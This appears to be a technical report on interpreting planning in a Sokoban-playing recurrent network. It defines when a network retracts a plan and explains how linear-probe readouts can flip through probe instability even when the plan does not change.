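# Distinguishing decoded plan retraction from probe instability in neural networks

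## How a plan is decoded from a network

A plan in a neural network is a represented course of future action that will guide the network's behaviour unless its later computation changes it. Researchers look for plans by training probes, which are small classifiers that predict a chosen property (such as the direction in which an object will next move) from the network state, meaning the network's internal activations at one moment. The probe's answer at that moment, with its confidence, is the readout. If the top answer differs between two moments, the readout has flipped. A flip can result from a retraction, in which the network abandons all or part of a plan that it held but had not carried out, or from probe instability, in which the plan stays the same and only the probe's answer changes.

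Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. In one puzzle, the first readout for a square with a box on it was "right", meaning that the agent (the piece the network steers) would step right onto that square and push the box onto a target. Within the next twelve ticks, the readout changed to "down", a move that would push the box aside, although nothing on the board had moved. A tick is one pass of internal computation, and a recurrent network may make several before each action. The target lay at the mouth of a corridor with another box at its far end, so the first push would have sealed the corridor and made the puzzle unsolvable. A retraction is therefore plausible, but a probe that misread the earlier state would have produced the same two readouts.

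### Sokoban and the DRC network

Sokoban is played on a grid of walls and open floor. Bush and colleagues used an eight-by-eight version with four boxes and four targets. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and wins by getting every box onto a target. Moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box blocks it, in which case nothing moves.

The agent can push boxes but never pull them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, attribute much of the game's difficulty to this rule, because one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A box in a corner can never be moved out, because the agent would have to stand inside a wall to push it. A box that blocks a corridor may cut the agent off from everything beyond it. A good player therefore has to decide the order and direction of many pushes before making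 the first, so the game is a natural place to look for plans inside a network.

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of model-free planning*, designed it to be general, with no built-in planning procedure. Its training is model-free, meaning the network learns from rewards alone and has no simulator of the game in which to try out moves. Bush and colleagues trained their copy on 250 million game steps, after which it solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

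The DRC that Bush and colleagues studied stacks three ConvLSTMs, recurrent layers that store their memory as a grid and update each position from the positions around it. Each layer's grid is eight by eight, like the board, with 32 numbers at each position. The network runs the whole stack for three ticks before every move, which makes nine layer updates per move. The top layer's output feeds the bottom layer on the next tick, and a pooled summary of the whole grid goes back to every position, which lets information cross the board quickly.

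The network's state has the same layout as the puzzle, so a researcher can start with the 32 numbers at a square's position to learn what the network represents about that square. In a DRC that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed, however, many of the 32 channels (the separate grids of numbers that make up a layer's memory) were offset from the board by a few squares.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

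A linear probe gives every possible answer, or class, a score:

s_k = w_k · g + b_k

Here g is the vector of activations, w_k is a vector of weights for class k, and b_k is a constant called the bias. To compute the score s_k, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the products and adds the bias. The class with the highest score is the probe's top answer. Logistic regression, the usual training method, turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each exp(s_k) by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. Bush and colleagues left out the bias, so their smallest probe has five classes times 32 weights, or 160 parameters.

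The weights don't change after training, so any later flip means that g has changed. But g holds more than the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels in their network's three layers and counted 59 that maintain the plan. The other 37 include channels for target positions and for the next move, and 21 in which they could find no pattern. If a probe puts weight on any of these 37, its scores can change while the plan stays the same.

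A nonlinear probe adds at least one stage of computation between activations and scores, so it can detect patterns that no weighted sum captures, such as "exactly one of these two activations is high". However, it may also compute an answer that the network never computed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this doubt about a well-known experiment in which nonlinear probes recovered the full board from the activations of a network trained only on lists of moves from a board game. The probes may have reconstructed the board themselves.

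The danger is greater with plans because a capable decoder can fill in later steps from earlier ones. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this with a decoder that predicts the entire action sequence at once. No predicted step can then depend on a previous prediction, so any coherence across steps has to come from the activations. Bush and colleagues used simpler decoders, linear probes that read very little of the state at a time.

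### What the Sokoban probes predict

Bush and colleagues chose two targets, both defined for individual squares. *Agent approach direction* is the direction of the agent's next move onto the square. *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Each target has five classes: up, down, left, right and never. "Never" means that the agent will not step onto the square again, or will not push a box off it again, before the episode ends.

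They also tested whether the network instead stores a sequence of timed moves, such as "left in one step, up in two". Probes that read a whole layer at once, with 10,240 parameters each, predicted the action a given number of steps ahead only slightly better than probes given only the board. Any plan the network holds therefore seems to be stored by location rather than as an ordered list of moves.

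The training data came from running the network for 3,000 episodes, about 107,000 moves, and the test data came from another 1,000 episodes on separate levels. Separate probes were trained for each layer, five times each from different random starting points, on states taken after the last of the three ticks in each step. One version of the probe reads only the position that matches the square, and a second reads the three-by-three patch around it.

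Accuracy is a poor score for these probes because on most boards the agent never touches most squares again. Suppose nine squares in ten belong to the class "never". A probe that always predicts "never" is 90% accurate but has decoded no plan. Bush and colleagues used macro F1 instead. For one class, F1 combines precision P (the fraction of the probe's predictions of that class that are right) with recall R (the fraction of true cases it identifies) as 2PR/(P + R). Macro F1 is the unweighted average over the classes, so "left" counts as much as "never", and the probe that always predicts "never" scores only about 0.19.

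By this measure the single-square probes do well. The published per-class scores average about 0.87, 0.93 and 0.87 for box push direction in the first, second and third layers, and 0.80, 0.86 and 0.85 for agent approach direction. Probes given only the board reach about 0.25 or less. Single arrows are less reliable than these averages suggest. In the third layer, nearly one in five of the probe's "left" predictions for box pushes was wrong. The three-by-three probe raised F1 for that class from 0.81 to 0.92, so some of the errors probably occur because a single square is too small an input. That would be consistent with channels whose activations are offset from the squares they represent.

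The correct label for a square depends on what the agent went on to do. If the probe correctly reads the network's initial route and the network then switches to another, the scoring counts that early readout as an error, just as it would a misreading. A high F1 shows that the readouts usually agree with later behaviour, but it cannot show whether the disagreements come from dropped plans or misreadings.

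### Thinking steps

During ordinary play, many flips occur because the agent has carried out part of its plan. Once it has pushed a box off a square, the correct readout for that square becomes the direction of the next push there, or "never" if there isn't one. If the plan sends one box right across a square and later a second box down across it, the readout should flip from "right" to "down" after the first push, even though the plan hasn't changed.

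Thinking steps remove this source of flips. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define them as time steps in which the network receives the same observation repeatedly and its chosen actions have no effect on the game. The board stands still while the computation goes on. If i is the encoded board and h_n the network's full state after tick n, then

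h_n = f(i, h_{n−1})

with i constant. Each state follows from the one before it and from an input that never varies, so no new information from outside can explain a flip. That leaves the network's own continuing computation, and the question of whether it altered the plan or only something else to which the probe responds.

Bush and colleagues gave their network five thinking steps, or 15 ticks, at the start of 1,000 episodes and decoded its state at every tick. Macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both targets, so on average the readouts moved towards what the agent later did. Random flickering would not produce this rise, but the average does not explain any single flip. The low scores in the first ticks may partly reflect unfamiliar states, because the probes were trained only on states from the end of a step.

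The extra ticks also improve play. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. Bush and colleagues built levels like the one in the opening example, with corridors from two to 14 squares long. Their network solved at least half of the shortest levels without any thinking steps, but needed three steps to solve at least half of the longest. In the longest corridors, the decoded route grew backwards from the far box in stages, and the readout at the entrance changed once the route reached it. This is the best reason to interpret the flip in the opening example as a retraction, because the readout changed when the rest of the decoded plan made the old move impossible.

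### Maps of the plan

The 64 readouts for one moment can be drawn as a map of the plan, with an arrow for each direction and a blank square for "never". The arrows usually connect into routes from boxes to targets. The probe applies the same 160 weights at every square and uses only the activations at that position, so it cannot adjust one arrow to fit its neighbour. The continuity of the routes must therefore come from the network state.

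The maps have faults, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a route. Bush and colleagues picked some of their examples because the map from at least one layer was a complete solution, but even then the maps from other layers often contained mistakes. They suspect that these are mostly options the network considers before reaching its final plan, since nearly all of them disappear later. That may be right, but probe errors that clear up as the network's state settles would disappear in the same way.

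The same doubt applies to the maps in which a whole route disappears. Bush and colleagues call this evidence qualitative, and "suggestive" of a network that evaluates its plans. For stronger evidence they rely on interventions, in which they edit the state and watch what the agent does. They give five examples of each pattern, all from levels they designed by hand to make the plans easy to see, and don't report how often routes disappear in ordinary play. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave groups of AI agents the same research question and a trained network, but not the paper. (Chung is an author of both studies.) The groups recovered 75.8% of the paper's findings on average. They did better on what probes can decode than on how plans form and change, which hints that the findings about plans forming and changing are harder to reproduce.

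In one of the hand-built levels, the map first shows the upper-left box going down a corridor to the central target. This is the shorter route, but the box would block the corridor and cut the agent off from another box and target. Over the following ticks, a longer route replaces it. In another level, the map shows two boxes going to the same target during the first three ticks, although only one of them could reach a different target. By the fifth tick, the map shows that box going elsewhere. Both changes make sense as repairs to a bad plan. A third case is harder to judge because the map shows the shortest route after the first tick but not after the second, and it is doubtful whether one tick is long enough for the network to have held a plan.

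Taufeeque and colleagues saw something similar in 2024 with their own probe, which first predicted that one box would go down and right and later predicted a different route. In a small level with two equally good paths, the agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left. Because this change is visible in the agent's moves, the evidence for it doesn't come from the probe alone.

A probe's output can also flip when two routes are equally good, even if the network has no plan to retract. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) studied a box with two equally good routes to its target, reading the network's channels directly instead of using a probe. Both routes were present early on, with similar activations, and about four ticks later one had suppressed the other. A probe that must give a single answer for the box's square would have to output one route from the start, and its output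 might flip before the network had settled on either.

Bush and colleagues also changed the board mid-episode. When they added a wall across the decoded route, the route changed to go around it in all five published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the decoded route switched to the shortcut in three out of five. These flips have a known cause in the input, which makes them easier to interpret than flips during thinking steps.

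When a level has no agent on the board, the network still forms routes from boxes to targets, but in some of these levels the whole map goes blank after many steps. Bush and colleagues describe this as the network forgetting its plan and have no explanation for it. Neither the network nor the probe was trained on anything like these levels, so the plan may be gone, or it may still be there in a form the probe cannot read.

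## What counts as retracting a plan

A network can abandon a whole route or a single push, so it helps to define retraction for the smallest piece of a plan that a probe can read. In Sokoban such a piece, or plan element, might be "the next push off this square goes right". A network retracts a plan element between a moment t and a later moment u if:

- at t, the network's state represents the element;
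- if planning had stopped at t, that representation would have guided the agent's moves;
- the agent has not carried out the element by u; and
- if planning stopped at u, no representation of the element would guide the agent's moves.

A network holds an element when it represents the element and would act on that representation. Let P_t be the set of elements that the network holds at t, and X the set that the agent carries out between t and u. The retracted elements are then

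R = P_t \ (P_u ∪ X)

which means everything in P_t that is in neither P_u nor X. The network doesn't need to have a replacement, and the change doesn't need to be an improvement.

Existing definitions of a plan are either too narrow or too wide to identify retractions. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined a plan as the sequence of the agent's future actions. Taken literally, this means a dropped route was never a plan, only a wrong prediction, yet the same paper describes the network revising its plan for one box. Bush and colleagues define plans as sequences of potential future actions, which includes any route the network briefly considers, so every rejected option would count as a retraction. Asking what the agent would have done if planning had stopped avoids both problems, because a dropped route then counts as a retracted plan only if it controlled behaviour at the time.

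### Why each condition is needed

Without the condition on representation, a change of habit would count as a retraction. A network might have no plan, only a tendency to push boxes onto adjacent targets. If another tendency later outweighs this one, the agent's next move changes, but the network has not abandoned a plan. Taufeeque et al. (2024) offer a stricter test of representation, in which a simple model must be able to extract the actions from the network's state and editing the state must change those actions.

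A researcher can't test the stopping condition by simply cutting a DRC off after any tick. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed in 2025, "path channels" hold the plan, and separate channels pick out the next move and pass it to the output at the last of the three ticks, so the output after the first tick would reveal little about the plan. A fairer test would freeze the path channels and let the rest of the network finish the step.

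In *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018) recorded from a brain area that prepares arm movements while two monkeys waited to learn which of two opposite targets to reach for. On about a tenth of the two-target trials, no cue came and the monkeys had to choose a target and reach at once. This came close to stopping the planning itself. The plan decoded during the wait often predicted their choice, which is good evidence that they would have acted on it.

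A chess-playing network shows why the last condition concerns whether a plan guides moves, not just whether the network represents it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the network inside the engine Leela Chess Zero, which can choose a move in one pass through 15 layers. To see what it would play if it stopped early, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and sent the intermediate activations to the output stage. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at an intermediate layer but not at the end. The network still represented later moves of the winning line, and a probe could decode the third move in up to 79% of these puzzles, compared with 90% of the puzzles the network solved. A network could therefore stop acting on a line that a probe can still read, which would be a retraction without a flip.

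The change was not a correction either, because in 97% of these puzzles the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher for the move it had rejected. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations to reduce the network's preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

It is debatable whether the network ever planned to play the winning move. It never acts from an intermediate layer in normal use, and it plays much worse when forced to. Without its last layer, its chess rating fell from 2268 to 1670 Elo. An intermediate choice may therefore be a half-finished calculation. A DRC agent does act after every third tick, so the definition is easier to defend when t and u are the ends of steps.

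A change counts as retraction only if the plan element has not yet been carried out. This condition excludes execution, which also changes a square's correct label. Taufeeque and colleagues found that after a move, the new positions of the agent and the box produce activations with the opposite sign to the plan, which delete the move just made. In the path channels, a completed push therefore fades much as it does when the network gives up a route, and a researcher would need the record of the agent's moves to tell the two apart.

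Finally, postponing a plan does not count as retracting it. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then comes back to the first. When it switches to the second box, its next move no longer helps move the first box along its route, but the agent will still follow that route later.

### Changes that resemble retraction

When a plan first forms, elements join P and none leave. This usually appears on a probe's map as a change from "never" to a direction. The probes have no class for "not yet decided", so an early "never" may mean either that the network intends no push there or that it has not yet planned for that square. A flip from "never" to "right" is therefore poor evidence of retraction.

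Newer agents show the same gradual filling in. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained Sokoban agents that make only one pass through their layers per move, and decoded the agents' planned movements with Bush and colleagues' probes. They set the probes' thresholds so that about 93% of the predicted movements were right, and measured recall. A four-layer agent had more complete plans at first, but a two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves. Since the thresholds kept precision high, recall probably rose more because missing movements appeared than because wrong ones were replaced.

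Extension adds elements to the end of an existing route without changing the existing ones. If an older arrow changes at the same time, the network may have extended one part of its plan and retracted another. Extension is especially fast when the agent "paces", or walks in a loop without touching a box. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, the decoded plan grew by 2.03 squares per step during these loops, compared with 1.37 at matching times outside them. Counting every flip would therefore probably show a peak during pacing even if the network retracted nothing.

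A response to a new observation can meet all four conditions. If a wall appears across a planned route and the network chooses another, it has retracted the first route. But the wall forced the change, so this doesn't show that the network can detect a flaw in a route by itself. Studies of self-correction should count such cases separately, or use thinking steps to exclude them. New information doesn't always change the plan. When Bush and colleagues removed a wall and the network kept to its longer route, they conjectured that it treats some routes as complete and stops searching.

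Wavering between nearly equal options is harder to exclude. If two routes are almost equally strong, tiny changes in the state can put one ahead and then the other. Each reversal seems to satisfy the definition even though there was hardly a commitment to abandon, since a slight disturbance at t would have led to the opposite choice. One remedy is to count a network as holding an element only if small disturbances would not change what the agent does. This would matter in practice, as Taufeeque and colleagues found that moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan their network chooses, in ways unrelated to which plan is better.

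### How the Sokoban network prunes a path

Each path channel stands for one or more directions, and a high activation at a square means that a box (or, in some channels, the agent) will leave it that way. To update these activations, the network uses kernels, small grids of weights that compute a square's new value from its neighbours. Some kernels extend a path by one square. In simplified form, for a path that runs to the right,

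new a(x + 1) = k · a(x) + other terms

where a(x) is the "right" activation at square x and k is a positive weight. Other kernels do the same in the opposite direction, so paths grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. If a(x) is positive, the path gets longer. If a(x) is negative, the same weight pulls the neighbouring square down, so the kernels that build a path can also erase it.

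Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in a 20-by-20 level:

1. A path grew backwards from the target to a junction, where it could go straight on or turn. The kernels for straight paths have larger weights, so it went straight on.
2. The path met a wall, turned, and ran into a second wall.
3. At the second wall, the layer's output gate, which controls what the layer passes on, became strongly negative. This made the path channel negative at that square.
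4. The extension kernels carried the negative value back along the path and weakened the most recently added squares.
5. The straight path lost strength at the junction, and the turn became active. A new path grew from there until it met the one coming from the box.

The correct route was in place four steps after the path reached the second wall. To check that the negative values caused the reversal, the researchers made them positive. The network then failed to backtrack and drew its path through the wall.

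They repeated the test on 512 levels, choosing moments when a plan's activation fell by more than half in one step after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, which store moves more than about ten steps ahead, but in only 48.9% in short-term channels. So this mechanism explains most sudden falls in distant parts of a plan. For nearer moves, other mechanisms, including competition between routes, also produce negative values.

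Pruning counts as retraction when it erases a route that already guides the agent. The same mechanism can also discard a line of search, as it did in the 20-by-20 level. The path that hit the wall there had grown from the target and had not yet connected to the box, so the agent would probably not have acted on it if planning had stopped then.

### Competition between routes

When several directions are active at the same square, the short-term path channels compete. Each one strengthens itself and weakens the others, an arrangement known as winner-takes-all. Ignoring the network's other inputs, the score for direction i is roughly

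s_i = p · a_i − q · (sum of the other directions' activations)

and a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, then squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. By the end of training, the average weights had reached about 0.5 for p and 0.2 for q. If "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, their scores are 0.20 and 0.13, so the ratio between them has grown from 1.2 to about 1.5 in one update. Repeated updates leave one direction active.

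Long-term channels are not part of this competition, so the network can use them to store a later push from a square without disturbing an earlier one. When two boxes must leave the same square in different directions, the first push blocks the second in the short-term channels. Once the agent has made the first push, the block disappears and the second push moves from the long-term channels into the short-term channels.

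In the level with two equally good routes described earlier, Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights through which "down" and "right" compete. Both routes then stayed active, which confirms that the competition normally eliminates one of them.

The losing route in that level was probably never a held plan. The winning route was already slightly stronger early on, so the agent would have followed it even if planning had stopped then. The network therefore chose between candidates and did not retract a plan. If the losing route had been stronger at first, it would have been a held plan briefly, provided its lead was large enough to survive small disturbances.

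### A two-route level, tick by tick

This level and its numbers are invented for illustration. Four squares form a two-by-two block, with A at the top left, B at the top right, C at the bottom left and D at the bottom right. A box stands on A, and D is the target. The agent starts above A and can walk round to the squares left of A and C. B has walls above it and to its right.

The box has to go down to C and then right to D. It can't go right to B and then down to D, because the agent would have to stand inside a wall to push it down from B.

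The network has one thinking step (ticks 1 to 3), then an ordinary step (ticks 4 to 6), and then the agent pushes the box down. An activation of at least 0.3 represents a push, and the box would first go in the direction of the stronger push at A.

| Tick | Right at A | Down at A | Down at B | Right at C | Plan if planning stopped | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | None | Nothing held yet |
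| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Right | First formation of a plan |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Right, then down | Extension of the plan; the rival route also grows |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 | Right | Retraction of "down at B", caused by the wall |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 | Down, then right | Retraction of "right at A"; the rival becomes the plan |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Down, then right | Suppression of the old route, which no longer guided the agent |
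| 7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.6 | Right | Execution of "down at A" |

Suppose a probe read these activations perfectly, outputting the strongest push at each square, or "never" where no push reached 0.3. Its output would flip six times, but only the flips at B on tick 4 and at A on tick 5 would be retractions. The retraction at B also shows that a network can hold a plan for an impossible push, since the agent would have set out on the route that led there.

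### Can a network hold rival plans at once?

Bush and colleagues describe their network's planning as a parallel search. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), by contrast, found no evidence that their network represents several plans at once or compares their values. They tried and failed to decode a value for each plan. They also found that the amount of thinking a level needed did not track the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. They expressed low confidence in this conclusion because the network might search in a way that neither test would detect.

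The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. In all five of Bush and colleagues' examples of parallel planning, the network extends several parts of its plan in the same tick, such as routes from two different targets. These parts can belong to one solution. Rival plans would be different routes for the same box, and the agent could follow only one of them.

The 2025 work by Taufeeque and colleagues shows rival routes and the mechanism that chooses between them, but it is less clear that the network compares the routes' value. Walls send negative activations along a path and targets send positive ones, which is a kind of evaluation, and the researchers' slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, call the result "sort of a value function". However, the activations don't reflect a path's length, even though training penalized every step. In one test, the researchers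 wrote two unfinished routes into the network's starting state, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and kept the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short instead, the network kept the shorter one. The network thus holds rival routes for a while, but it seems to favour the one that connects most quickly and strongly, which is usually the shorter.

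Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute. *Three-dimensional reach trajectories as a probe of real-time decision-making* cites recordings by Cisek and Kalaska in which neurons in the premotor cortex appeared to represent two possible reach targets in parallel. Dekleva and colleagues saw the same pattern when they averaged over trials, but they also saw it in simulated animals that planned only one reach at a time and nearly always began with the same target. In single trials, the monkeys' activity passed a cut-off for dual representation only 6% of the time in one monkey and 3% in the other, compared with 84% and 87% in simulations of two simultaneous plans. The Sokoban result doesn't have this weakness, because both routes appear in a single run on one level.

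### Faded and restored plans

Activations vary by degrees, so a plan can fade without any clear moment of abandonment. Taufeeque and colleagues found this when they tested the DRC, which learned on 10-by-10 boards, on a 40-by-40 level. The path's activations decay as it gets longer, and the network fails to solve the level. The network has retracted a route if the route guided the agent and then became too weak to do so, even if no obstacle or rival was involved. It never held a route that was always too weak to guide the agent. A fixed cut-off, such as a fall of one half, helps find candidates, but only the effect on the agent's moves can separate these cases.

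The maps that go blank when there is no agent on the board are hard to classify for a different reason, because there are no moves for a plan to guide. The lack of a replacement plan doesn't matter. To test whether a plan had been retracted, a researcher would have to put the agent back at different moments and see what it did.

A network may also drop a plan and later restore it. If it holds an element at step t, not at t+1, and again at t+2, it has retracted the element once and then formed it anew. Comparing only the first and last states would miss both changes. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) produced something like this by editing a network's state to impose a worse plan. In most cases, once the edits stopped, the network formed a better plan and followed it. They suspect this happened partly because they edited only one square at a time, which left conflicting information about the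 rest of the route in place. Some of the old plan may have survived throughout, so the network could have retracted one push while still holding most of the route around it.

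## Why a probe's answer can change when the plan does not

A trained probe is a fixed formula, so it returns the same answer for the same network state, apart from tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic. "Decoder noise" is therefore a misleading name for probe instability, because nothing inside the probe is random. The probe's answer flips only when the network state changes, but that change may be outside the part of the state that holds the plan.

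### How the margin moves

The margin is the gap between the score of the probe's top answer and the score of a rival. For a linear probe with top answer A and rival B, it is

m = s_A − s_B = (w_A − w_B) · g + (b_A − b_B)

The weights and biases are constants, so when the state changes by Δg, the margin changes by

Δm = (w_A − w_B) · Δg

If this makes the margin negative, the readout flips from A to B. Let d = w_A − w_B. Moving the state perpendicular to d does not change the margin, however large the movement, but a small movement along d can flip the readout. The shortest movement that brings the margin m to zero has length m/|d|, where |d| is the length of d.

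Part of Δg may be a change in the plan, and the rest a change in something else:

Δm = d · Δg_plan + d · Δg_other

A flip in the probe's answer reflects a real change in the plan, such as a retraction, if it comes from d · Δg_plan, but is probe instability if it comes from d · Δg_other.

This split is only approximate in a real network. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues tested their own division of channels by erasing what each group had carried over from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 plan channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The 37 matter much less, but a change in them can still affect what the agent will do.

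To illustrate the formula, suppose a state has only two activations, p and q. The first encodes the plan for a box, and is positive if the network will push the box right and negative if it will push it down. The second depends on how near the agent is and has nothing to do with the plan. The probe's margin for "right" over "down" is m = 2p + q.

| Case | p | q | Margin | Readout | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
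| Start | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Right | Right |
| Only q falls | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.2 | Down | Right |
| q is just as low, but the plan is stronger | 0.9 | −0.8 | 1.0 | Right | Right |
| Only the plan changes | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.8 | Down | Down |
| The plan changes and q rises | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Right | Down |

When only q falls, the readout flips even though the plan has not changed. If p is 0.9 instead of 0.3, the low value of q does not flip the readout. The readout can also stay at "right" after the network has switched its plan to "down", if q rises at the same time, so a steady readout does not prove that the plan is unchanged.

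### Small margins

The smaller the margin, the less the state has to move before the readout flips. A margin's size is only meaningful relative to how much the margin usually moves from one tick to the next, because doubling all of a probe's weights and biases doubles every margin without changing any of its answers.

Small margins are likely when the network has nearly equal options, as in the level with two equally good routes. In that network, "down" strengthens itself more than "right" does, and Taufeeque and colleagues say this breaks ties. A probe has its own weights and may break the tie the other way, so its readout could flip from "right" to "down" even if the agent would have gone down all along.

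Ties may also explain a pattern in the Sokoban maps. Bush and colleagues saw far fewer mistakes in the maps of box pushes than in the maps of the agent's own steps, where most mistakes concerned walking between pushes. An agent crossing open floor often has several equally short routes, so small margins should be common there. This is an inference, since the paper doesn't report margins.

### Features that merely accompany the plan

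In the invented example, a probe with no weight on q would have made no mistakes. Logistic regression can still put weight on q if that improves predictions on the training data. If agents usually push a box towards the nearest target, a channel that marks targets helps predict the push even though it doesn't encode a plan.

According to Taufeeque and colleagues, this happened with earlier Sokoban probes, which put weight on "spuriously correlated" channels as well as on the path channels. To test this, they edited the network's state, using either the path channels or the probes' weights as a guide, and counted how often the agent then made a different move that they had chosen. For the agent's own steps, edits guided by the path channels succeeded 53.2% of the time and edits guided by the probe 20.7%. For box pushes, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%, a gap no larger than the margins of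 error. The evidence against the probes is therefore much stronger for agent steps than for box pushes.

In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained those probes with a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero. Bush and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks weights but seldom removes them, so their probes probably keep at least a little weight on all 32 channels. However, their probes read a different network, in which the proportion of channels unrelated to the plan may differ.

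A correlated feature can cause a flip only if it changes. The board does not change during thinking steps, so a channel that marks the targets should soon settle and stop changing the margin. Channels for the agent's next move can keep changing, so they are more likely to cause a flip. In ordinary play, the agent's position also changes. For example, a box-push probe with weight on the agent's position could flip while the agent paces, even though the plan for the boxes stays the same.

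Reading only the path channels would not entirely remove the problem. One channel that tracks rightward pushes also responds to the current positions of the agent and the boxes. To check their channel labels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from 17 yes-or-no features, five describing the board and 12 describing future moves. For box-movement channels, the predictions had a 66.4% correlation with the real activations, while the correlation using board features alone was below 20% for every channel. So these channels carry information about future moves, but much of their variation comes from something else. The researchers mention the gradual growth of plans and traces of rejected routes, which yes-or-no features cannot capture.

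### States unlike the training states

Training fits the probe's weights to the states in the training data. In other states, the same activation may mean something different, but the probe will still decode it the same way.

Bush and colleagues trained their probes only on last ticks but also used them on intermediate ticks, in their averages over thinking steps and in two of the five examples they give of each planning pattern. The other three examples use only last ticks. The maps of the blocked corridor at the start of this report also use only last ticks, so a mismatch between ticks cannot explain the flip from "right" to "down" there.

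In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed in 2025, one third-layer channel marks the agent's position at the first tick of a step. At the last tick, the same channel becomes active across the whole board if the agent is about to move left. A probe trained only on last ticks could learn to treat this activation as a sign of a left move, and would then mistake the position marker for a left move at every first tick. The resulting flips would recur every three ticks.

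It is unknown whether this happens in Bush and colleagues' network. They don't compare their probes with probes trained separately for each tick, which would test it directly. Comparing only readouts from the same tick of each step would avoid the problem. The problem can't arise in the newer agents of Anokhin and colleagues, because they make one pass per move.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examined language models that run the same block of layers several times before producing a word. It used the logit lens, which applies a model's own output layer to its intermediate states, to measure how often the top word at each stage matched the word the model finally produced on eight prompts. For a model called Ouro, the match rate was 1–7% in the middle of a loop but 64–71% at the checkpoints where training had scored its predictions. Unfinished computation could explain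 a low match rate before the first checkpoint, but it can hardly explain the low rate between later checkpoints, where the answer seems to disappear and return.

Another looped model, Huginn, had a match of 15–25% at every depth until the end, where it was 63%. The study attributes this to Huginn's training, which used varying numbers of loops, so its output layer had to work with states from many depths. The Sokoban probes resemble Ouro's output layer more than Huginn's, because they were trained only on states from one stage.

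Ordinary language models show a similar mismatch between layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens favours some words over others until the very end of the network. The tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer, largely avoids this bias. But in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a restricted version of the tuned lens made the correct answer slightly harder to read in four of six models.

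Retraining a probe on the unfamiliar states can show whether the information is still there. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied probes trained on language models before post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant) to the same models afterwards. At the position where the model forms its answer, the old probes did worse, and the loss grew with depth. In tests about who had written a text, the separation between the two classes fell by an average of between 0.7 and 1.9 standard deviations in the upper third of the network. Probes retrained on the new states could still decode the information, but in four of six model families they did less well than before on at least one set of texts. So the old probes were misreading information that was still present, though some of it may also have become weaker.

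Some changes of conditions do less damage. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained a probe to detect when a language model had mixed up which item in a prompt belonged with which. Without any change to the probe, it remained better at this than the model's own confidence in all six models when the prompts had new vocabulary, new filler text or more distracting material, and in five of the six when two of these changes were combined. But only the input changed, and the probe always read the same stage of the computation, so these results are weaker evidence about probes that move from one stage to another, as the Sokoban probes do.

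A probe may also be less reliable at the start of an episode. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues left the first five steps of every episode out of their probe data because the plan is "still forming" then, but they still used the probe on those steps, where most pacing begins. On hard levels, its F1 was 51% at the start of a pacing loop and 68% at matching times in other episodes, compared with 86% on the standard test data. Because the times were matched, the gap between 51% and 68% probably means that plans really are worse when pacing begins. The drop from 86% to 68% is harder to interpret, because it could come from unfinished plans, unfamiliar states, or faulty labels.

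### The label problem

The labels record what the agent eventually does, not what the network plans at the time. If the network holds plan A and later adopts plan B, every state from the episode is labeled B. Before the switch, the probe is therefore marked wrong if it correctly decodes A and right if it mistakenly decodes B.

In the blocked corridor example, Bush and colleagues decoded the plan to push the box right from the state after the third tick. Without thinking steps, the agent acts on that state, pushes the box right and fails the level, so the correct label is "right". With five thinking steps, the network passes through the same state but keeps computing, and the agent later pushes the box down, so the correct label is "down". The same readout from the same state is therefore correct in the first run and wrong in the second.

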